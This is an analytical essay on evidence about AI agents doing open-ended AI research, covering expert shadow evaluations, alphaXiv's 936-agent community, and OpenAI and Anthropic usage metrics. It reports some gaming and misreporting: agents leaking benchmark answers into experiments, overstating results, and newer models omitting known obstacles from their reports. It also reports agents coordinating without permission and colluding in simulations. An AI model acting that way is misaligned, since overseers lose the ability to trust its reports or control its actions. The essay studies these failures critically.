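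The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, one of the five members of its core team, coauthored the original TabPFN paper. Africa's notes show a direct sign of bias. He wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he marked the remark as one he would leave out of a review. But anyone can check the page count, and the AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, raised many of the same objections.

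Agents have also struggled with this kind of work when a program graded it instead of a human. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published papers, removed the method each had introduced, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to invent one that would beat the existing baselines. The agent succeeded in one of 15 evaluations. GPT-5 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

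In 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, Cong Lu says that the scaffold gave the agents too little guidance and that a stricter one would easily solve some of the problems. Lu helped create the automated research system AI Scientist. He is surely right about some of the problems, since a program could enforce a page limit, reserve money for writing and stop agents from ending exploration early, but it is less clear how a program could make an agent think of a better experiment.

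After two pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had tried to improve the scaffold. They studied the logs, raised the model's reasoning effort and asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to fix the faults they had found. More reasoning helped with the literature review and the writing. Fable 5 gave great weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without addressing the main problems, much as the agents did in their research. Most of the surveyed collaborators had thought a better scaffold might rescue a failed run.

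The agents also had to hand in a paper, whereas a person with six failed approaches might report that to a supervisor and ask what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. The requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for a positive result after 14 of its 120 hours.

The core team's opinions could also have influenced the results, because studies like this require judgement at every step. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. The paper says that some of the core team think this is unlikely. To limit the effect of these opinions, the team recruited collaborators with other views, collected predictions beforehand,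 and released the reviews and many of the records. They would like a future team to include people who expect to prove them wrong.

Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's own test, InnovationEval.

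Agents might greatly speed up AI development without answering questions like these, if companies can make enough progress by improving scores on fixed metrics. AI as Normal Technology doubts that this would be enough for explosive progress, because the slowest part of the work would set the pace, as laboratory experiments do for Robin. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share of AI development depends on open-ended questions.

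### A search engine for telecom faults

Agents also tended to stick with their first approach in an industrial project. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an attempt at Nokia Bell Labs to improve a search engine for telecom engineers. When an engineer files a ticket about a fault, the search engine looks for a document about the same problem or its solution.

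The researchers call the task open-ended because the agents could change the training data, the way the system represents documents, and the model itself. By the definitions used so far, it is also verifiable, since a program can measure Recall@1, the share of queries for which the top result is correct. Because the agents had a clear score, any trouble must come from the number of options they had to search, not from a lack of feedback.

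The best agent reached a Recall@1 of 0.343. The company's best system, designed by people, scored 0.380, and an earlier human-designed model of the same type as the agent's scored 0.200. The agent therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the two human-designed systems. On Recall@10, which counts relevant documents among the top ten results, it closed only about 60%.

The company's system re-ranks the first results, uses a language model to generate additional training data, and combines several models. The agents never tried any of these techniques. Even in some runs where the instructions described them, the agents kept adjusting a single model. They made rather arbitrary changes, such as raising the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

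The set-up may have encouraged this. Min and colleagues gave single agents a list of variables to change so that they would look beyond settings like the learning rate, and the agents mostly switched between the options on the list. The groups of agents had three assigned areas, none of which was re-ranking. The researchers could have added the missing techniques to the search, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having agents discover a system.

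Campaigns with several agents scored lower than those with one, but Min and colleagues conclude that the layout had no substantial effect. The five single-agent campaigns scored between 0.274 and 0.343, and the three multi-agent campaigns scored between 0.204 and 0.265, even though one of those three ran 132 experiments. If the layout made no difference, the multi-agent campaigns would get the three lowest scores only one time in 56. But they also started from a smaller language model than the single agents did and rarely replaced it, which could explain the whole difference.

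The agents had a clearer advantage in cost and time. A campaign with Cursor's model cost roughly $150 to $200, and the project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human-designed systems. Min and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the agents began with data, code, tests and baselines that people had built. People also had to supervise the agents, which stopped early, repeated experiments and left processors half idle. One model often explained how to start a run instead of starting it. The researchers finally used a short script that restarted the agent whenever it stopped.

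### Four attempts with older models

An earlier study also let agents choose the research idea, within limits that people set. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments, judge the results and outline a paper. Claude Code, running models from 2025, carried out the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the four projects failed, and one led to a published paper.

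The failures were cruder than those of Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine two specific planning methods. When training was slow, the agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a much simpler design that no longer tested the idea. An agent also went ahead with a comparison even though the baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless. Agents announced success after obvious failures and described modest work as the first of its kind.

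The teams, scaffolds and tasks all differed, so this comparison doesn't measure progress. Still, the Opus 4.8 agents did much better at the things that had most obviously gone wrong before. They stuck to difficult engineering, checked their statistics and gave up claims that the evidence didn't support. Their remaining weakness was what Trehan and Chopra call a lack of scientific taste, a failure to see that an experiment can't answer the question.

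Their successful project tried to detect jailbreaks by checking how consistent a model's answers are. The method didn't work, and the paper explained why. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one person assessed it, and the person called it a borderline accept. A negative result can therefore be publishable, at least at a venue like this, if the paper explains why a plausible method fails. Nguyen complained that the TabPFN paper only listed methods that had failed.

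On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra rated AI's share of the experimental design, the execution and the writing at 95% or more. Yet people had chosen the fields, asked researchers who had written earlier papers which ideas were feasible, and ended most of the failing experiments. They edited the text with Claude in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims. In the successful project, a person also noticed that some of the output was degenerate. The 95% may be a fair estimate of AI's share of the work, but without that observation the paper could easily have been wrong.

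### Why acceptance by peer reviewers is weaker evidence

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers who didn't know who had written them. Kirgis and colleagues describe the two best-known cases. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings.

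These are real achievements, but people were involved in both. According to Trehan and Chopra, researchers picked the three AI Scientist-v2 ideas from 40 that the system had generated. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Workshops also usually have lower acceptance standards than main conferences.

Reviewers' decisions involve a lot of chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The two figures fit together. If each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers and they disagree on a share $d$, then half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted. The share of its accepted papers that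 the other committee rejects is

$$\frac{d/2}{a}=\frac{d}{2a}.$$

When $a$ and $d$ are both a quarter, this is one half. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would reject three-quarters of each other's choices, so reviewers do recognise quality, but not very reliably.

Agents make this worse because they can write many papers with little effort. If each paper from a system has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 30 has a 79% chance of at least one success. Readers learn very little about the system from an announcement that mentions only the accepted paper. AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed that they had submitted three papers, which makes their result more informative than a success reported alone.

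Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. A reviewer who had never worked on PFNs might well have noticed that the TabPFN agent's conclusion was too strong. But the reviewer would have needed to know two specific earlier papers to see that the alarm the agent proposed already existed.

Blind review avoids the main weakness of shadow evaluations, because the reviewers have no answer of their own to defend and don't know they are judging a machine's work. To combine the two methods, outside experts could grade the agents' papers alongside several human papers on the same question, without knowing which were which, and the developers could announce in advance how many papers they would submit. Kirgis and colleagues have released the TabPFN reviews and invite other experts to judge the agents' work.

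## Field observation of a community of research agents

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each worked on one question and had no contact with other projects. Human researchers have colleagues who read their drafts, repeat their experiments and argue with them, and agents might do better research with such colleagues too. In autumn 2026, alphaXiv, a website where people discuss preprints, tried this with 936 agents. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, with Markus Buehler of MIT among the senior authors. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. He thinks they support the common view among researchers that agents are good at finding mistakes and poor at finding new insights, but that both parts of this view need qualifying.

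### Twelve weeks on a shared server

The study ran from 19 August to 12 November, according to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). It began with one human laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People in each laboratory provided the hardware, set the budget and chose the research topics, but they were not supposed to write code, debug it or edit papers. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote up the results. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

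The agents posted 936 studies, with their code and data, to a shared preprint server, an average of one each. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. That is only about ten messages per agent in twelve weeks, whereas OpenAI's agents averaged 270 each in a few days on the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of the alphaXiv agents must have worked largely alone or learned about each other's work from the papers.

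Most of the experiments trained or examined language models that had at most 14 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Other agents could therefore check a result by running the code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a smaller server of this kind that Schmidgall had helped to build. Researchers at Harvard opened another platform, ClawInstitute, in March 2026 (John, *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, 2026). The alphaXiv study is much more informative because it has a public archive of manuscripts, code, reviews and chats from hundreds of agents.

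Apart from a few controlled trials, Ahmad and colleagues observed a single community, so they can describe what the agents did but seldom explain why. CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the study has not been peer reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. Nobody has fully verified those reports, which might omit some interventions, such as an operator fixing a bug.

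### Corrections and audits

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result, and nobody had required them to. This is encouraging, but the number of corrections depends on how many mistakes the agents make as well as how readily they admit them. An agent that announces a result immediately will have more to correct than one that checks first.

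The agents also reported many failures. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. The agents may have reported failures more because of the credit rule than out of honesty, and a low success rate can also mean that the hypotheses were poor.

*How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows a correction on another platform, AITRAP, where agents register claims about their own community and challenge each other's. One agent had registered a prediction with a test that nobody could run because its key terms were undefined. Three challenges from other agents led to four versions of the test in three days, and the prediction eventually failed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how criticism can be useful by making a vague claim testable.

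Agents in the alphaXiv community also audited each other's results by recomputing headline findings from the saved output files. They reproduced every claim they tested. Earlier systems often reported wrong numbers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues, who found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts written by the AI Scientist system.

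Good records seem to make audits more accurate. The developers of DiscoveryAgent, another research system, took 50 claims from each of three systems and inflated the results in 25 of them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that auditing agents were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two systems. The developers were testing their own product, but the result is plausible because auditors need records to check claims against.

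An audit that starts from saved output can confirm only that the reported number follows from that output. If a model has seen the answers to a test, the audit will show that its accuracy was calculated correctly, even though the result is worthless.

Rerunning the experiments is a harder test. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes an attempt by SAI Labs to check papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, agents reproduced more than two claims in 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight. The agents reran experiments where they could, and some of the failures may have been their own, so these results don't show that agents' papers are more reliable than people's.

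### Reviewers who read and reviewers who run the code

In the last week of the study, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At Agents4Science a year earlier, AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, but people helped make the final choice, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.*

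The new journal's referees read only the text. When they stopped work because the API credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

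A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A more systematic test produced a similar picture. The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions are faulty, an objection from such a referee raises the probability of a fault only slightly:

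$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{11/16}{11/16+10/16}\approx 52\%.$$

More referees of this kind would not help much. If three of them judged independently, 97% of the faulty drafts would draw at least one objection, but so would 95% of the corrected ones. Maier also reports that the agents shared blind spots. The objections to the corrected drafts are partly understandable, since those drafts openly disclosed the limitation. But the editor noted that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

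Their criticisms were more useful as suggestions for experiments. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the data the authors had deposited. Testing the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and testing the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A journal could therefore use cheap referees to list possible faults and scripts to test them. It would have to test the minor criticisms too, because they accounted for almost a quarter of the overturned conclusions.

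This is consistent with the audits that reproduced every claim. A number can be correct while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, for example because the authors left out a comparison that would have explained the effect.

### How agents misread null results

An experiment has a null result when it finds no statistically significant effect. Of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. People also make this elementary mistake. Suppose an agent tests two methods on 50 questions each, and they score 60% and 66%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so the second method may be no better than the first or much better.

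To support a claim of no effect, a researcher has to say how large an effect would matter and collect enough data to rule out one that large. In this example, narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 2,000 questions for each method. The agents had the code to run more tests, but their budgets may not always have allowed it.

In other cases, agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. One study plotted thousands of errors, caused when the agents exceeded a limit on requests to a model, and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Recomputing the results from the output files would not have caught the mistake, because it would have reproduced the plot exactly. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions, but the true share may be lower because referees that see only the text object so readily.

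### Crowding around an early leader

Many of the agents chose familiar topics and made small changes to existing tests. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less. This is one of the study's few causal results, because the researchers changed what the agents could see.

A simple case illustrates the cost. Suppose that method A really scores 60 and method B 62, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of four points. After one test of each, A appears to be ahead with probability

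$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{4\sqrt2}\right)\approx 36\%.$$

If every agent then switches to A, nobody tests B again and the mistake remains. If 20 agents test each method ten times before comparing results, A scores higher only 13% of the time. Sharing scores early therefore does little harm when the first measurement is reliable, but a lot when it is noisy. Chen and colleagues' agents also shared a leaderboard and converged on similar methods, but their scores kept rising.

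The agents had access to hundreds of studies on a shared server but seldom built long lines of research on each other's work. Chains of citations were no deeper than expected by chance, and CafeF reports that agents favoured papers from their own group. Twelve weeks is a short time for a research tradition to form, although agents can write and read papers in hours.

### Agent papers and human preprints

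Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts without the authors' names. iXBT gives the mean scores out of ten:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

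The score of 9.32 is hard to believe. Most of the agents' abstracts with null results claimed more than the evidence allowed, and the agents' own journal complained of exaggeration in most submissions. One possible explanation is that agents write in a cautious style and the judges rewarded it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites evidence that AI reviewers change their scores when somebody rewrites a paper's rhetoric without changing its content.

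The study contains another reason to distrust such scores. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 configurations of text-only AI judges with a simple check using text with its words scrambled, and all 21 failed. The Gemini judges also read only text, so the scores in the table need support from human graders or tests of the code.

Judging novelty is especially difficult because a judge must know what others have already done. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), the models Astra and Sonnet gave an average novelty grade of 1.0 when they had an earlier paper that answered the question, and 3.3 when they had only papers on the same topic. A judge without the relevant earlier papers may well consider an old idea new. The small measured gap in novelty between agents and people could therefore be smaller or larger than the true gap.

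The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant. Replications probably score well on rigour and badly on novelty whether agents or people do them, so the table may reflect one laboratory's procedure more than research agents in general.

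### What the continual-learning studies contributed

The second comparison concerns continual learning, the problem of training a model on new material without making it forget the old. This was the agents' largest line of research. Ahmad and colleagues compared its 125 core studies with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a remedy that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves and went no further. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that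 others could use.

The human papers were a highly selected sample. Conferences favor new ideas, and researchers abandon many projects before submitting anything, whereas the agents' sample included work that no conference had chosen. But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. The odds that a paper introduced something new were 1 to 4 for the agents and 9 to 1 for the people. If human submissions were no more original than the agents' studies, conferences would have to accept original papers at 36 times the rate of other papers to produce that difference.

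The comparison of remedies is less fair. A paper by human researchers has little chance at a major conference if its method fails to beat the best existing one, so nearly all accepted papers report success. The agents got credit for negative results, so they had less reason to keep adjusting a method until it beat the existing ones. SAI Labs' replication attempt also suggests that some of the claims in the human papers would not hold up if checked.

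Studying small models may also have limited the agents. Some phenomena appear only in larger models, and a result on a small one may interest fewer people. But a researcher can invent a training method or a benchmark on a small model, so model size doesn't explain why the agents so rarely tried. They tended to stop at a diagnosis, which is consistent with the shadow evaluations, where agents retreated to narrower claims when an idea failed.

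A fairer comparison would give human researchers and agents the same questions, models and computing budget, include every finished project, and have experts grade the results blind. This would be expensive, but planning a research programme around evaluations by two Gemini models could waste much more money.

### Grants, credits and sceptics

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, and Asaria and colleagues both argue for designing the organisation of large agent populations in advance. They cite the agents at OpenAI that were meant to work in isolation but coordinated without permission in July 2026. They propose rules modelled on those of human science, adapted to researchers that work quickly and can be copied.

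In Asaria and colleagues' population, where principal investigators compete for computing time, an agent can also decline a call for proposals with a written argument against doing the work. One of the three AI judges on the panel considers whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the risk is worth taking.

Some principal investigators act as sceptics, who compete for grants to replicate or refute other agents' results and never exchange messages with the agents they check. The agents share results at internal conferences, which are spaced out so that different approaches can develop before everyone sees which is ahead. This is meant to prevent the herding seen in alphaXiv's trials. Reputation comes from successful projects. If the judges can see it, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding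 line to stop early winners from collecting all the grants.

The evidence so far comes from the designers' own deployment. Laboratories of agents filed about 150 proposals, and a few dozen won grants. In work on growing large models from smaller ones, one laboratory reported a small gain. Another, which had no stake in that result, won a grant to rebuild the whole training procedure and count the small model's training toward the computing budget. This second laboratory reported 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, or the same quality with about 30% less computing. Several laboratories that had never been in contact tested the same claim and did not all agree.

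This is how a scientific community ought to treat a promising result. It doesn't show that the grants were responsible, because an orchestrator might have ordered the same replication. The institutions also have problems. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, since agents can write them with almost no effort. The judge of risk gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale. If it lowers every score by roughly the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but if it penalises bold ideas most, the panel will favour safe ones.

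Törnberg concentrates on publishing. Under his proposal, the people or organisations that operate agents would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. They would record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Editors would first decide whether a paper was sound and consider its importance separately, so that careful replications and negative results could enter the record. Criticism could change a paper's standing at any time.

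The alphaXiv results suggest that the credits would need strict conditions. A review costs four cents, so agents could easily earn credits with text-only comments that barely distinguish a faulty paper from a corrected one. Törnberg expects superficial reviews and suggests reviewing the reviews. A journal could go further and give credits only for criticisms that come with a script and are confirmed when somebody runs it.

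Deciding what is important would remain difficult. People had to review the alphaXiv studies afterwards to find those that deserved attention. Reviewing 936 studies at an hour each would take one person more than five months of full-time work.

Törnberg has designed a journal for agents, MoltJournal, that implements five of his seven principles, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results. The best support for enforced rules comes from simulated markets, cited by Asaria and colleagues, in which such rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. Törnberg proposes testing whether rules have a similar effect on research by giving matched populations of agents different publishing rules and comparing the scientific records they produce.

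## Usage records and surveys from inside AI companies

In alphaXiv's study, people were supposed to stay out of the agents' work. Inside AI companies, researchers use agents all day for work they need done, and the companies keep records of that use. OpenAI published two reports based on such records, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. The company sells the agents it is assessing and chose the measures, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Still, even Naam, who thinks forecasts of rapid self-improvement are badly wrong, says OpenAI has set the standard for openness that other companies should match.

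### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* puts that figure at $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October, when the heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000. At $150 an hour, the rate in Chen and colleagues' study, $2,400 would pay for two days of a person's work, though running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, fits a trend that matches the fourfold rise from August to October.

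Agents' total running time has also increased greatly. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, where a workday is eight hours of continuous running. If people work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays for each human workday. OpenAI's figure for mid-August was 3.1, and before June agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

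OpenAI's 3.1 figure is based on agents' running time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes the figure as three days of research output for every day that people work.

By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers at OpenAI ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Running a small fleet is therefore ordinary there. OpenAI's September count includes subagents, and a single request to an orchestrator can start 15 of them, so a person running 16 agents may be talking to only one. "Researchers" here means everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

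Fleets are less common elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that a little over 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and two others were paid contractors.

### Success with and without help

Figures in OpenAI's two reports seem to conflict. In September, OpenAI wrote that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. In November, it reported that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without any intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. Task lengths are measured in human working time, as in METR's time horizons.

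The September figure is a share of successful tasks, whereas the November figures are shares of successful and failed tasks together. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that succeed with or without help, and $i$ the share of those successes that involved an intervention. The share that succeed without help is then

$$u=s(1-i).$$

Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks and 44 succeed, 24 of them with help. Then 55% of the successes involved an intervention, and the agents completed 20% of all tasks without help. Both reports could describe the same 100 tasks.

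By the same formula, if over half of the successes still involved an intervention, October's rate of 35% without help would mean that more than 70% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded. If the overall success rate was lower than that, agents must have needed help less often than before. Either would be a considerable improvement, but combining the figures is a little risky because OpenAI changed its method between the reports. Neither figure counts the direction people give an agent before it starts.

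### Which kinds of work agents finish

The success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar, iXBT and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some rows cover a single type of task, and others cover broad categories.

| Work | Share that agents completed without help |
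|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models | 25% |

This order is surprising because verifiers are most common in software, where fleets have completed very large projects, yet code is at the bottom of the table and communication is near the top. One reason may be that the coding work in the table is harder than those projects. The Bun fleet had an old program to copy, while code that serves a new model has to work quickly and correctly with systems that keep changing.

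Another reason may be that a good verifier makes failures easier to see. Serving code that gives wrong answers has obviously failed, but a summary that omits an experiment's most interesting result may look fine to every reader. If so, the 69% for communication partly reflects a lenient standard, and agents may not be much better at writing up research than at building the tools for it.

Researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning, the most open-ended part of their work. In August, planning still accounted for a minimal share of the tokens that agents produced. That share probably understates the agents' role in planning slightly, because recommending an experiment takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it. But the low share fits OpenAI's description of its staff as the people who set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

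### How reliable the success rates are

An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. Suppose it recognises 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. A true success rate $r$ would then appear as

$$m=0.9r+0.1(1-r)=0.1+0.8r.$$

A reported rate of 35% would mean a true rate of 31%, and a reported 13% would mean 4%. Errors of this kind would make the improvement since March look smaller than it was.

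The problem would be worse if the classifier became easier to fool as the agents improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier that relied on such reports would count more failures as successes, so the measured success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

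OpenAI reduced this risk in September by using only tasks whose actual outcome the classifier could determine. That is sensible, but open-ended questions are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the published rates probably describe well-defined work better than research as a whole. For example, if 40% of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

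Changes in what researchers delegate are harder to correct for. For example, a researcher might give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring rises from one task in ten to four in ten, the agents' overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though they haven't improved at either kind of work.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. This is plausible because technical help and the monitoring of runs, the two uses with the highest success rates, were among the fastest-growing between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same set of old tasks, or by calculating each month's success rate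 for a fixed mix of work.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale of levels to rate how far AI has automated the company's research and development. Its headline figure is the share of this work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries it out under human supervision. Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August.

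This 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's index also covers work that people keep for themselves. A company that gave agents only a few easy jobs could score well on OpenAI's measure and badly on Anthropic's.

The rapid rise also depends partly on where the levels begin and end. If there was a quarter of the work in February where Claude already did most of it but fell just short of leading, a modest improvement could have moved all of it to the level where Claude leads by August. Publishing the share of work at every level for each month would show whether this happened.

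Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work by another copy of itself, or credit whoever describes a project confidently with responsibility for it. People could check for these errors by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

Even an accurate 26% would not mean that research had become dramatically faster. If it were a share of working time, and Claude reduced that time to zero, people could complete the remaining work at most

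$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35$$

times as fast as before. Supervision takes time, so the gain from this part of the work would be smaller. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, however, which could make the total gain larger. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though Naam notes that the company expects to reach that threshold soon.

### What researchers would give up for their agents

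OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

The answers also suggest roughly how much faster the respondents think agents make them. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents match ten without when agents multiply output by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. The true multiple is probably lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people but keeps all its computing power should lose less than 40% of its output.

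A standard model from economics takes both answers into account. Let output be $A L^{a}C^{1-a}$, where $L$ is labour, $C$ is computing power and $A$ is the multiple that agents provide. A team that is indifferent between losing its agents and losing either of the other two has

$$A=0.6^{-a}=0.7^{-(1-a)}.$$

This gives $a\approx0.41$ and $A\approx1.23$, so agents would raise output by about 23%. This estimate is rough because it depends on the model and uses medians from two hypothetical questions. But even people who value their agents this highly may be describing much less than a doubling of output.

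In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The count doesn't show how strong their preference was. An agent is also available at night, which makes it attractive to work with even if its work is worse.

A survey by METR (2026) distinguishes between speed and value. Speed is the difference in how long a task takes, and value is what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For example, an agent might take an hour to make charts that would take a person five. If nobody would have made those charts without an agent, the fivefold speed-up is a poor measure of their value. OpenAI's question about headcount is closer to value than to speed, so it is more informative than asking people how much time they save.

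### Who had the main ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped implement those ideas.

Pretraining researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

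The second pretraining researcher's account shows how hard it is to divide credit. A flawed idea and its correction are each worth little without the other. Mathematicians would probably name both contributors as authors of a proof produced this way. But a researcher who has to name the source of the main idea will name only one, and people may well remember their own suggestions better than a tool's.

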